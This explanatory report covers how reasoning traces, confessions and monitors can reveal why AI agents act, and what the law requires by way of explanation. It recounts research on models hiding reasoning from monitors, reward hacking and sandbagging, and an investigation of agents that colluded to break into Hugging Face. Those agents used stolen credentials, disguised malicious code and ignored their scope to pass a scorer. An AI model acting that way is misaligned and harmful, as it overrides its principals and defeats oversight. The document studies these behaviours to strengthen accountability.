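A developer can change a trace without ever scoring it, because the same parameters generate the trace and the answer. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and others in which scoring only the outputs led to obscured reasoning, which then carried over to tasks outside the training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway. In a run with a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the traces didn't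 match what the model did, while a run without that penalty produced faithful traces. This preliminary comparison covers only two runs, but it suggests that a penalty unrelated to honesty might still affect it.

Ordinary training can also help. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers sometimes made traces more monitorable without rewarding the traces themselves. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and allowing longer responses could reduce them even when performance improved. The study links the gains partly to the models settling into a narrower range of reasoning patterns. This makes a model easier to follow, but a hiring model could also settle into reasoning that is predictably prejudiced.

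### How much control models have over their traces

Concealment requires a model to change what it writes while still doing the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, describes tests of this ability in 13 reasoning models, using more than 13,000 tasks. The researchers took problems from existing tests of science, general knowledge, programming and tool use, and added an instruction about the trace, such as to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to each sentence.

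The models rarely complied, with success rates from 0.1% to 15.4%. The conference paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind 5% of the time. The models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

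Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small model trained on mathematics, it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automated search found prompts that gave models more control, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

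OpenAI took these results as reassuring, with reservations. Writing in lowercase is only a stand-in for hiding misconduct, and a model might be better or worse at hiding misconduct. The test also measures what a model can do when asked, whereas training changes the model's parameters directly. A model that can't avoid the word "chromosome" on request might easily learn to avoid it after thousands of low scores, so the March results don't show that it is safe to penalize candid traces. OpenAI warned that direct pressure on traces could still reduce monitorability.

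The March figures also no longer describe the best models. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. According to Anwar and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon usually writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. In documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models.

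In November 2026, OpenAI reported which parts of a model's development contribute to this trend. Models reasoned better without a written trace when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, measured as lower "perplexity". Some changes to model architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control over the trace. This seems to conflict with the March result, in which reinforcement learning reduced control, but that result came from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the November finding is only that reinforcement learning can increase control.

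draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more ability to work without written reasoning. This is a problem that no reward for traces can fully solve. Developers want models that predict text well, and such models need their traces less.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

Another approach leaves the trace alone and has the model write a separate report on its own conduct after finishing a task, which OpenAI calls a confession. *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that training judges the confession only on honesty and does not penalize the model for what it admits. A model that cheated on a test keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets a further reward for admitting it.

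This deliberately separates answerability from accountability. It resembles giving a witness immunity in exchange for her testimony, and it has the same drawback that the conduct goes unpunished.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that tricks the judge of its work usually won't also trick the judge of its confession, because telling the truth is easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If denying that it cheated would fool the judge of the confession half the time, admitting it is the better strategy as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated, and checking one admitted fault takes less work than searching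 for every possible fault.

They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge often accepted the label. As training continued, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose, eventually approaching 100%. In the researchers' example, the model wrote in its confession that it had tried to alternate sentence lengths, labeled them, and failed to meet the requirement.

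Training mattered most when the model had done something wrong. The model became much more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure. But confessions got worse on a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. The test's prompt told the model it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures, the model admitted it had submitted wrong answers but didn't clearly say it had done so to stay under the limit.

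These cases, which the researchers describe as borderline, are the most important failures for an overseer who wants reasons, because the confession described the act but left out the reason for it. The hiring model might similarly confess that it applied the certificate rule to only one of the two candidates, without mentioning age.

Age is difficult for another reason. Models were more likely to confess wrongly when they failed out of confusion than when they cheated intentionally, and a bias absorbed in training is probably closer to confusion. There is also no line of code the judge can inspect to confirm an admission. If a denial and an admission look equally believable, the argument that honesty is the easiest strategy no longer applies.

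Confessions also mainly cover what someone thought to ask about, whereas a trace may reveal a problem nobody anticipated. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions instead of traces, it often did worse at detecting the influence of hints and biases, though confessions helped in some cases. But confessions work for models that write no trace, and the judge doesn't need an answer key, so developers can include them in all their reinforcement learning.

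Immunity for confessions also has to cover the choice of which model to release. A developer might train two versions of a model without penalizing admissions in either, then compare their confessions and release the one that admits less. That choice penalizes admissions, and repeating it over many versions will favor models that keep quiet.

### Rewarding traces for being informative

Anwar and colleagues reward the trace itself without anyone judging whether its content is good or bad. Their objective uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A trace should receive a higher reward if reading it makes the model's output easier to predict than reading the prompt alone does.

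For each prompt, the model generates several traces, each followed by an output. The training process then calculates how probable each output would be after each of the traces. The reward for a trace is

r = (1/length of output) × [log P(output | prompt, its own trace) − log(average P(output | prompt, each trace))]

Suppose the hiring model writes four traces about candidates A and B. One quotes the certificate rule and states that only B has a certificate, and the model then picks B. The probability of "B" is 0.95 after that trace and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 after the other three, for an average of 0.55 across all four. If the output is a single token, the informative trace gets a reward of log(0.95/0.55), or about 0.55. A vague trace that also ended in "B", with a probability of 0.5, would get about −0.10.

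The method also concentrates on the less informative traces, so a model can't raise its score just by improving traces that were already clear. And it penalizes the model when the same trace starts to lead to different outputs. Without that penalty, the model could develop a private code in which, say, "both candidates are strong" always means it will pick B.

The training uses no monitor and no list of forbidden behaviors, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. The researchers tested it on three models whose earlier training had made their traces worse.

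| Model | How its traces got worse | Before the new training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Rewards for short traces | Average rating for completeness and clarity fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on science questions | Recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Training to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor | Cheated on 86.3% of tasks; monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating | Cheated on 26.6%; monitor caught 37.4% |
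| GPT-OSS-120B | Training on documents about hiding product defects and about a monitor that could lead to its shutdown | Denied a defect in 55.6% of cases; monitor caught 39.5% of the denials | Denied it in 24.5%; monitor caught 93.1% |

The customer-support model in the last row gave the clearest result. Multiplying the figures shows that undetected denials fell from about 34% of the cases with a defect to about 2%. The coding model also improved greatly, but roughly one in six of its programs still cheated without being detected. In the first row there was little to recover, and rewarding longer traces worked about as well. But in the coding test, when length was rewarded until the traces were equally long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

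The training also changed what the models did. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", where the model behaves as before but its trace exposes the behavior, from "replacement", where the model reasons and acts differently. The coding model mostly showed replacement. Before training, its traces described a general solution while its program stored the answers to the visible tests. After training, its traces more often described what the program did, and it wrote correct programs 48.6% of the time, up from 11.2%. This change was an improvement, but a company that had tested the old model would have to test the new one from the beginning.

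The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter model that nobody had deliberately made worse. On three sets of harmful requests, one monitor's accuracy in predicting whether the model's response would be safe rose by 11 percentage points on one set and about 5 on the others. The traces became shorter. The gains hardly changed when the researchers removed places where a trace had copied the final answer. However, they found no increase in how much the trace influenced the answer on these requests.

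Nobody yet knows whether the gains would persist through further training or hold up against a model that actively tries to evade monitoring. Estimating mutual information would also require a lot of compute for agents that take many steps. A trace can be informative but hard to read, and a monitor can misjudge even a clear trace.

The formula has a more basic limit for the hiring company. The candidate's graduation year is already in the prompt. If the model picks B with probability 0.95 after every trace because A is older, the two probabilities in the formula are equal, and the reward is log(1), or zero. A trace that mentions the age bias gets the same reward as one that praises B's teamwork. The method rewards a trace for distinguishing between decisions the model might have made on the same applications, so it helps little when a bias is so consistent that the decision rarely varies.

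### Careless reasons and reasons written for the reader

The main objection to leaving traces unrewarded is that the model has no incentive to be thorough. Training keeps whatever helps produce a high-scoring answer, which may not be what a reader needs. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found bad reasoning behind correct answers even though no monitor was reading it. A hiring model might skip considering a foreign qualification because the verdict is the same either way.

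The objection to rewarding stated reasons is that the model will write them to please whoever scores them. Cai, Wang and colleagues found that the automated judges they tested were more lenient toward wrong answers that came with plausible explanations. If judges like these provided the reward, training would favor plausible explanations whether or not they were true.

For oversight, the second problem is usually worse. Suppose, for illustration, that age decides 10 of 100 rejections, and the traces never mention age in the other 90. A careless model might mention age in 6 of those 10 cases. If a trace doesn't mention age, the chance that age decided the rejection is then 4 in 94, or about 4%. A model trained to avoid objectionable remarks might mention age in only 1 of the 10, which makes the chance 9 in 99, or about 9%, barely below the 10% the overseer started with. A sufficiently careless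 model would be just as uninformative, but a penalty on objectionable remarks tends to remove the facts an overseer would object to, while carelessness has no particular tendency to do so.

The objection applies more strongly to some rewards than to others. Confessions are judged by a reader who rewards true admissions, so they are promising where someone can check the facts, such as whether a program stored the test answers. The mutual-information reward involves no reader to please, so it also can't ensure that an explanation includes the fact a particular reader needs. Rewarding explanations that recruiters approve of gives the model a reader to please without specifically rewarding truth. A company that fine-tunes its hiring model on recruiters' ratings should therefore ask them to rate the decision without showing them the trace.

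To correct the age bias, a developer should penalize the bias itself, for example by giving the model pairs of applications that differ only in age and lowering the reward when the verdicts differ. Since training on outputs can also affect traces, the developer should measure, before and after training, how much changing a candidate's age alters the decision and how often the trace mentions age when the decision changes. If the first figure barely moves and the second drops sharply, the training has taught the model to leave age out of the trace while still using it. The developer has to keep these measurements out of the reward, or the model could learn to satisfy them as well.

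## Establishing why agents acted after an incident

A counterfactual test requires running the model again, but after a serious incident an overseer may have only the records. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, then urged companies to have their most serious incidents investigated, including the agents' "motives", according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research attempted this for the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Here, a "motive" is a reason that explains what an agent did, and identifying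 one doesn't require assuming that the agent felt anything.

### How the attack came about

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task identifies a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions said agents would fail if they used any other method. But some tasks were impossible by mistake. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

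OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### What the investigators could see

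The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning trace.

The investigators didn't have all of this at first. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, and later another 200. On the second visit, they picked messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. This check, which OpenAI repeated with a larger sample, showed that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. With this set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages.

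The check changed their understanding of the incident. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says that before the third visit they knew the agents gave each other orders and vetoes, but couldn't tell whether these had any effect or were "some sort of weird play-acting". An investigator who stopped after carefully reading the first 80 transcripts could have quoted them accurately and still misunderstood what the agents were doing.

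The investigators also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers had no access either. So they couldn't repeat the evaluation with one thing changed. Cotra mentions one comparison they would have needed, giving the agents impossible tasks unrelated to hacking.

Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless. Sol's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have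 overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. They saw no sign that it did. But they mostly worked from a model's summaries and selections, even though they had access to the raw traces. Such summaries and selections can leave out the same information as the processed traces that developers give their customers.

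### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's first account was that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. OpenAI's technical report in August still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. (The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed.)

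The argument starts from the fact that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. One agent obtained its real flag and confirmed that the method worked. If the agents had only wanted the flags, they could have submitted them and stopped.

The agents didn't stop, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to learn more about the scorer and to make their cheating look legitimate. Some hoped Hugging Face held records of other runs that would show how the scoring worked.

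In fact, OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the flags the agents had generated would have passed. As with Othello, a false belief explains what the agents did. An investigator who looked only at how the scoring actually worked would have found the attack pointless.

The investigators also had Sol label the reasons in the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Sol found interest in the scorer in 97 traces and interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts in 89. Other reasons included gaining shared infrastructure or credentials (66), exploring in case something useful turned up (44), following another agent's assignment (25) and helping other agents (21). When Sol had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

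These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Nearly all the agents mentioned both leading reasons, so the conclusion about the main motive depends on Sol's judgment of which mattered more. The investigators say that they had no time to check the labels carefully and that the two motives were often hard to separate. The passage where an agent decides to join is short, so two people could have labeled a random 20 of the 100 and compared their labels with Sol's.

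The agents' conduct is better evidence. It counts strongly against the idea that they attacked Hugging Face to get the flags, but less against the idea that they wanted worked solutions, because an agent that expected the scorer to read its transcript could also have benefited from an example of a solution that looked legitimate. Wanting worked solutions and wanting information about the scorer both make sense for an agent trying to pass a check it expected. There is good evidence that the agents were trying to pass such a check, but it is less certain that most of them wanted information about the scorer in particular.

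The conclusion also describes the group, whose members had different roles and reasons. The agent that had organized much of the research into the scorer played only a small part in the attack. Another agent, which helped lead the attack, hoped to find hidden records of earlier attempts at its own task, and reasoned, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." Cotra says that many agents had no specific reason and joined because the project was already under way.

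If OpenAI allowed someone to run the main model again, a counterfactual test could help settle the question. The tester would give one group of agents the original instructions and tell another group, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If the second group submitted their flags and stopped, that would strongly support the investigators' account, while continuing to look for other agents' solutions would count against it. The test may still be possible, since OpenAI says it has moved the model to restricted storage.

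### Whether the agents knew they were out of bounds

The investigators found that agents often recognized in their traces that the attack wasn't part of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was a legitimate part of the task. These findings come from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they don't show what share of the 700 attackers recognized that the attack was outside their task.

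Such remarks are fairly credible because they don't help the agent that makes them. The agents expected a scorer to examine their actions but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. A scan for agents that shaped their reasoning traces to fool the scorer found none. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on traces. If so, that policy helped preserve some of the most useful evidence in the case.

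Recognizing the limit rarely changed what the agents did, but there were exceptions. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

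A scan of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, but none did. Their reasons included that reporting wasn't their task and that there was no user to tell, even though agents had internet access by then and could have looked for someone to contact.

The table separates what Wijk and colleagues learned from the agents' stated reasons from what they learned from the agents' conduct.

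| Conclusion | Stated reasons | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| The agents wanted to get past the scorer | 97 of 100 traces showed interest in the scorer | They worked on the problem for days after they could generate correct flags |
| They recognized that the attack was out of scope | Frequent remarks in a small sample | A few refused or held back from particular steps |
| They wanted to help one another | 21 of 100 gave this as a reason for joining the attack | Some ran experiments that risked their own task and could only benefit others |
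| They seldom tried to deceive people | Few remarks about doing so | A few described malicious changes as harmless |

The first conclusion has the best support, because the conduct would be hard to explain without the stated reason. The second depends almost entirely on the traces, because an agent that mistakenly thought it had permission might have attacked Hugging Face in much the same way.

The agents' conduct supports the third conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Many of the agents that volunteered for risky experiments believed the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Volunteering is poor evidence of generosity when an agent thinks it has little to lose. Still, some agents shared discoveries when they had nothing to gain, and one backed out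 of an experiment when it judged that the benefit to the others was too small for the risk.

The last conclusion is the weakest because it depends on Sol not finding something, and a model that describes deception too charitably is poorly suited to that search.

### Records the agents cannot change

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered some records of their own actions, although every case they found was a small and obvious test. If an agent can change the record of its conduct, an overseer learns little by comparing its stated reasons with that record, because a false record could match a false reason.

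Agents' stated reasons need supporting records that the agents can't change. A separate system that the agents can't access should write these records, and someone should copy them promptly. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a week after the attack ended, and by then agents had gained enough access that they could probably have edited it. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents made important edits, but can't rule it out.

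Comparing agents' transcripts with records held by someone else can also confirm when something happened, though not why. For example, Hugging Face reported that it had shut the agents out on July 13, and OpenAI's transcripts show agents losing access at that time.

### Dispositions, answers and duties

The clearest evidence about attributability is the share of agents that joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack took off joined it, which suggests a strong tendency to join such a project in those circumstances. But most of the agents OpenAI launched never found the board, and the transcripts cover only those that did. The attackers were also mostly copies of one model with similar instructions, so 700 of them provide much less evidence than 700 unrelated people would.

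OpenAI's own evidence shows how much the circumstances mattered. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. In a test designed after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The evidence supports the conclusion that the main model tended to go beyond its instructions when it had an impossible task, plenty of time and other agents to work with. It doesn't show how the model would have behaved with more at stake, a question that the agreement with OpenAI excluded.

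What the agents wrote in their traces as they decided to join is the closest thing to an answer from them, although it serves better as evidence than as an answer they could take responsibility for. Their messages to each other are less reliable because the agents were often trying to persuade one another. For example, one agent urged another to sacrifice its own task because the result "saves hundreds". Questioning the main model later would have produced only after-the-fact explanations, though these might have suggested new facts to test.

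The answer "task impossible, peers doing it" explains the agents' actions more than it justifies them. It resembles the reply of Anscombe's petty thief, who accepts the question but has no defense to offer. It could help an engineer, who might remove the impossible tasks or keep the agents apart. Hugging Face would also want to know why anyone had allowed this to happen, which it could not learn from any agent's trace.

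Only OpenAI could answer for the training. It reports that training sometimes rewarded the main model for exploiting its environment in unintended ways, and that this behavior became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. It also says that agents had learned in training to communicate through improvised channels. The agents' traces can show these habits, but not why OpenAI's training rewarded them or why nobody corrected this sooner.

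The same is true of the decisions to let the evaluations continue. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were again exchanging messages, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the system they were using to communicate. It took that system offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests on July 7. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know at the time that the message board existed or realize how significant the agents' communication was. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led to a faster response.

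OpenAI has since stopped training and running the main model. This protects other people from it, but also took away the investigators' best way to test the agents' reasons. OpenAI could have stopped using the model for research and still let investigators run it in a secure, isolated system.

### How independent the investigation was

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation for it to be called independent. OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the investigators could look only at July 7 to 13. Their report gives the official start as June 26, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from July 7 or later. The investigators could not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how the behavior arose in training, or whether OpenAI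 responded well.

At OpenAI's request, the seven questions included whether the benchmark had contributed to the behavior. That was a reasonable question, and the answer was yes. But it meant that outsiders could examine the role of other researchers' benchmark and not the role of OpenAI's training.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed the investigators to publish only 30 passages of raw reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. Critics added that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents.

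The investigators disclosed most of these limits themselves. They took no payment apart from the credits, and OpenAI agreed in advance that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and provided more data. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

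In a footnote, they also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also supports the critics, because a reader can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

The criticism is weaker against the conclusion about motive. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's account, and their version is arguably more embarrassing for OpenAI, since agents that try to fool the scorer cast doubt on the tests OpenAI uses to judge its models. The criticism is much stronger on training and on the decisions to continue, where the public has only OpenAI's account.

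## Setting duties of explanation for developers and deployers

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it could limit what they asked and what they published. A duty that somebody else enforces would take away some of that control. EU law already imposes such duties on companies that make automated decisions about people, and several proposals would require more of developers.

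### An actor and a forum

Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which an actor explains itself to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament, that can question and judge it. The actor may also face consequences, whether formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. Openness alone isn't enough, because publishing information doesn't guarantee that anyone in particular will examine it.

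A model's explanation supplies at most the first part of this relationship. The rejected candidate could ask the hiring model any number of follow-up questions and get an answer to each, but couldn't make the company hand over its records or reopen the application. Nobody would face consequences if the answers were false.

Even a truthful explanation from a person may not be enough. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a human resources employee who rates applicants with software because her managers encourage it and she is short of time. Nobody has trained her properly, so she doesn't know the software is unsuitable for some of the jobs. If an applicant asks for her reasons, she can honestly say that the ratings looked like the fairest way to rank people. Loi and Spielkamp think no reasonable person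 should be satisfied with that answer, and that blaming or punishing her wouldn't achieve accountability either.

The applicant may be entitled to an explanation from her but not from the managers who set her deadlines or the company that built the software. In that case, Loi and Spielkamp argue, the applicant gets answerability only in form. A useful duty therefore has to cover the people who made the important choices, and it needs a forum that can check their answers. An auditor could run a model hundreds of times, if given the right to, but an applicant can't. Loi and Spielkamp reviewed 16 sets of guidelines on AI in the public sector and found that these could be much clearer about auditors' rights and the purpose of audits.

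### The right to information about automated decisions

Since May 2018, Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people subject to certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much information this required.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2025), answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* reports that the agency gave her only a limited explanation, even though a court had ordered it to explain the procedure and principles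 it had actually applied to her data.

The CJEU adopted nearly the same standard. The agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

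The judgment also suggests that a national court could find an explanation sufficient if it tells the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Counterfactual tests check this kind of prediction. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

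The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. A company that describes principles it didn't apply has not met the standard, however sensible those principles are. But the judgment doesn't say how a company should establish which principles it applied. With a traditional scoring program, someone can look up how many points it deducts for a missed payment. Nobody wrote down the principles of a language model, so a company that uses one can find them only by experiment. Its duty to explain therefore arguably includes a duty to test the model.

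The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU had already read this broadly in the 2023 SCHUFA case, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarizes. A credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. By the same logic, a company probably can't avoid the duty by having a recruiter approve all of a hiring model's recommendations. But if the recruiter weighs the applications herself, the right may not apply.

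### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in that respect. It covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of" the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, such as those that filter job applications, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from such a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

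It is less clear when the right applies. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems of this type to December 2, 2027. Those rules are in a different chapter from Article 86, so on a literal reading Article 86 already applies. But they include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that no hiring system legally counts as high-risk until the later date. An overseer should get legal advice on the text in force before promising a candidate this right.

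| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the personal data | The deployer |
| To whom | The person the data describe, who can complain to a data protection authority or a court | The person the decision affects |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
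| Is faithfulness required? | In effect yes, but the law specifies no test | Not expressly, though a false explanation is hardly "meaningful" |
| Application date | May 25, 2018 | August 2, 2026 on a literal reading, but arguably December 2, 2027 for hiring systems |

Neither right is normally enforceable against a developer that only supplies a general-purpose model. Dun & Bradstreet had to answer because it had processed CK's data and produced the score itself, and a firm that sells finished hiring scores might be in the same position. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers the information they need to interpret the output, but the EU has postponed this requirement. For now, a deployer may owe an explanation without having a right to the developer's help.

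### Testing the certificate letter against the GDPR

Suppose the hiring company is in the EU and its recruiter always follows the model's recommendation. The rejected candidate asks for the information that the GDPR guarantees, and the company replies:

> Our system compares applicants with the advertised requirements. You did not have the required certificate. With it, you would probably have been selected.

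This letter should pass in the first of the two invented cases used earlier to illustrate counterfactual testing, where adding the certificate led the model to choose the candidate in most runs. The letter would be faithful there because it names a principle that the model applied, and the candidate can use that principle to argue that a foreign qualification should have counted.

In the second case, the certificate made almost no difference to the result, but a later date of birth made a large difference. The same letter should now fail, because its last sentence is false and the requirement it cites had little or no effect on the result.

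Whether the letter fails in practice depends on how the data protection authority checks it. An official who checks only that the letter is short, clear and consistent with the application would accept it, because the application really doesn't include the certificate. An official who asks the model to confirm the reason would probably accept it too. The letter would fail only if the official demanded the company's test results or had someone change the date of birth and run the comparison again. The company couldn't prevent this just by calling the model a trade secret.

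A cautious company might remove the risky sentence and write that the system "considered your qualifications, experience and other information in your application". That would be true in both cases, since the date of birth is in the application. This wording should still fail, because it gives the candidate nothing to challenge. But the CJEU said that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, not that companies must always give one, so some authorities might accept the vaguer letter.

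The letter is harder to judge if the missing certificate and the candidate's age were each enough for a rejection. The company could drop its prediction and say only that it rejected the candidate for lack of the certificate. That reason is real, but it leaves out a second principle that the model applied, which the candidate has a much better chance of challenging. The omission ought to count as a failure under the "actually applied" standard, but an authority that changed one fact at a time would miss it.

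Suppose the recruiter reads both applications carefully and treats the model's recommendation as one factor among several. The GDPR right may no longer apply, which leaves Article 86. She could write that the model recommended the other candidate and that she rejected this one for lack of the certificate. She would have described the system's role and, as far as she knows, the main elements of her decision. The article does not expressly require her to find out why the model made that recommendation. If the recommendation was based on age and changed her decision, her letter would be sincere but would hide that age led to the rejection.

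Adding a careful human reviewer could therefore lower the standard of explanation. An authority could prevent this by treating the model's reasons as a main element of the decision whenever its recommendation affected the outcome. That is a reasonable reading of Article 86, but not the only one. Both rights resemble strict moral answerability in that they apply even when no one was careless.

### When nobody can monitor the system

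These duties all assume that someone can find out why a system acted as it did. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, November 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that AI shouldn't become more capable at the expense of our ability to scrutinize it. The paper opens with a list of that year's incidents. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

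The thesis is persuasive because legal liability often depends on what someone knew or intended. Reasoning traces were the main evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack recognized it as outside their task. Monitoring records are also evidence about the company. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, thinks a criminal case over such an attack would be unlikely to succeed because the company would have to have been at least reckless. He adds that now that incidents have begun to happen, it shouldn't be so hard to prove that a company could have anticipated one. But a company that can't see what its agents are doing can more easily say that it didn't know.

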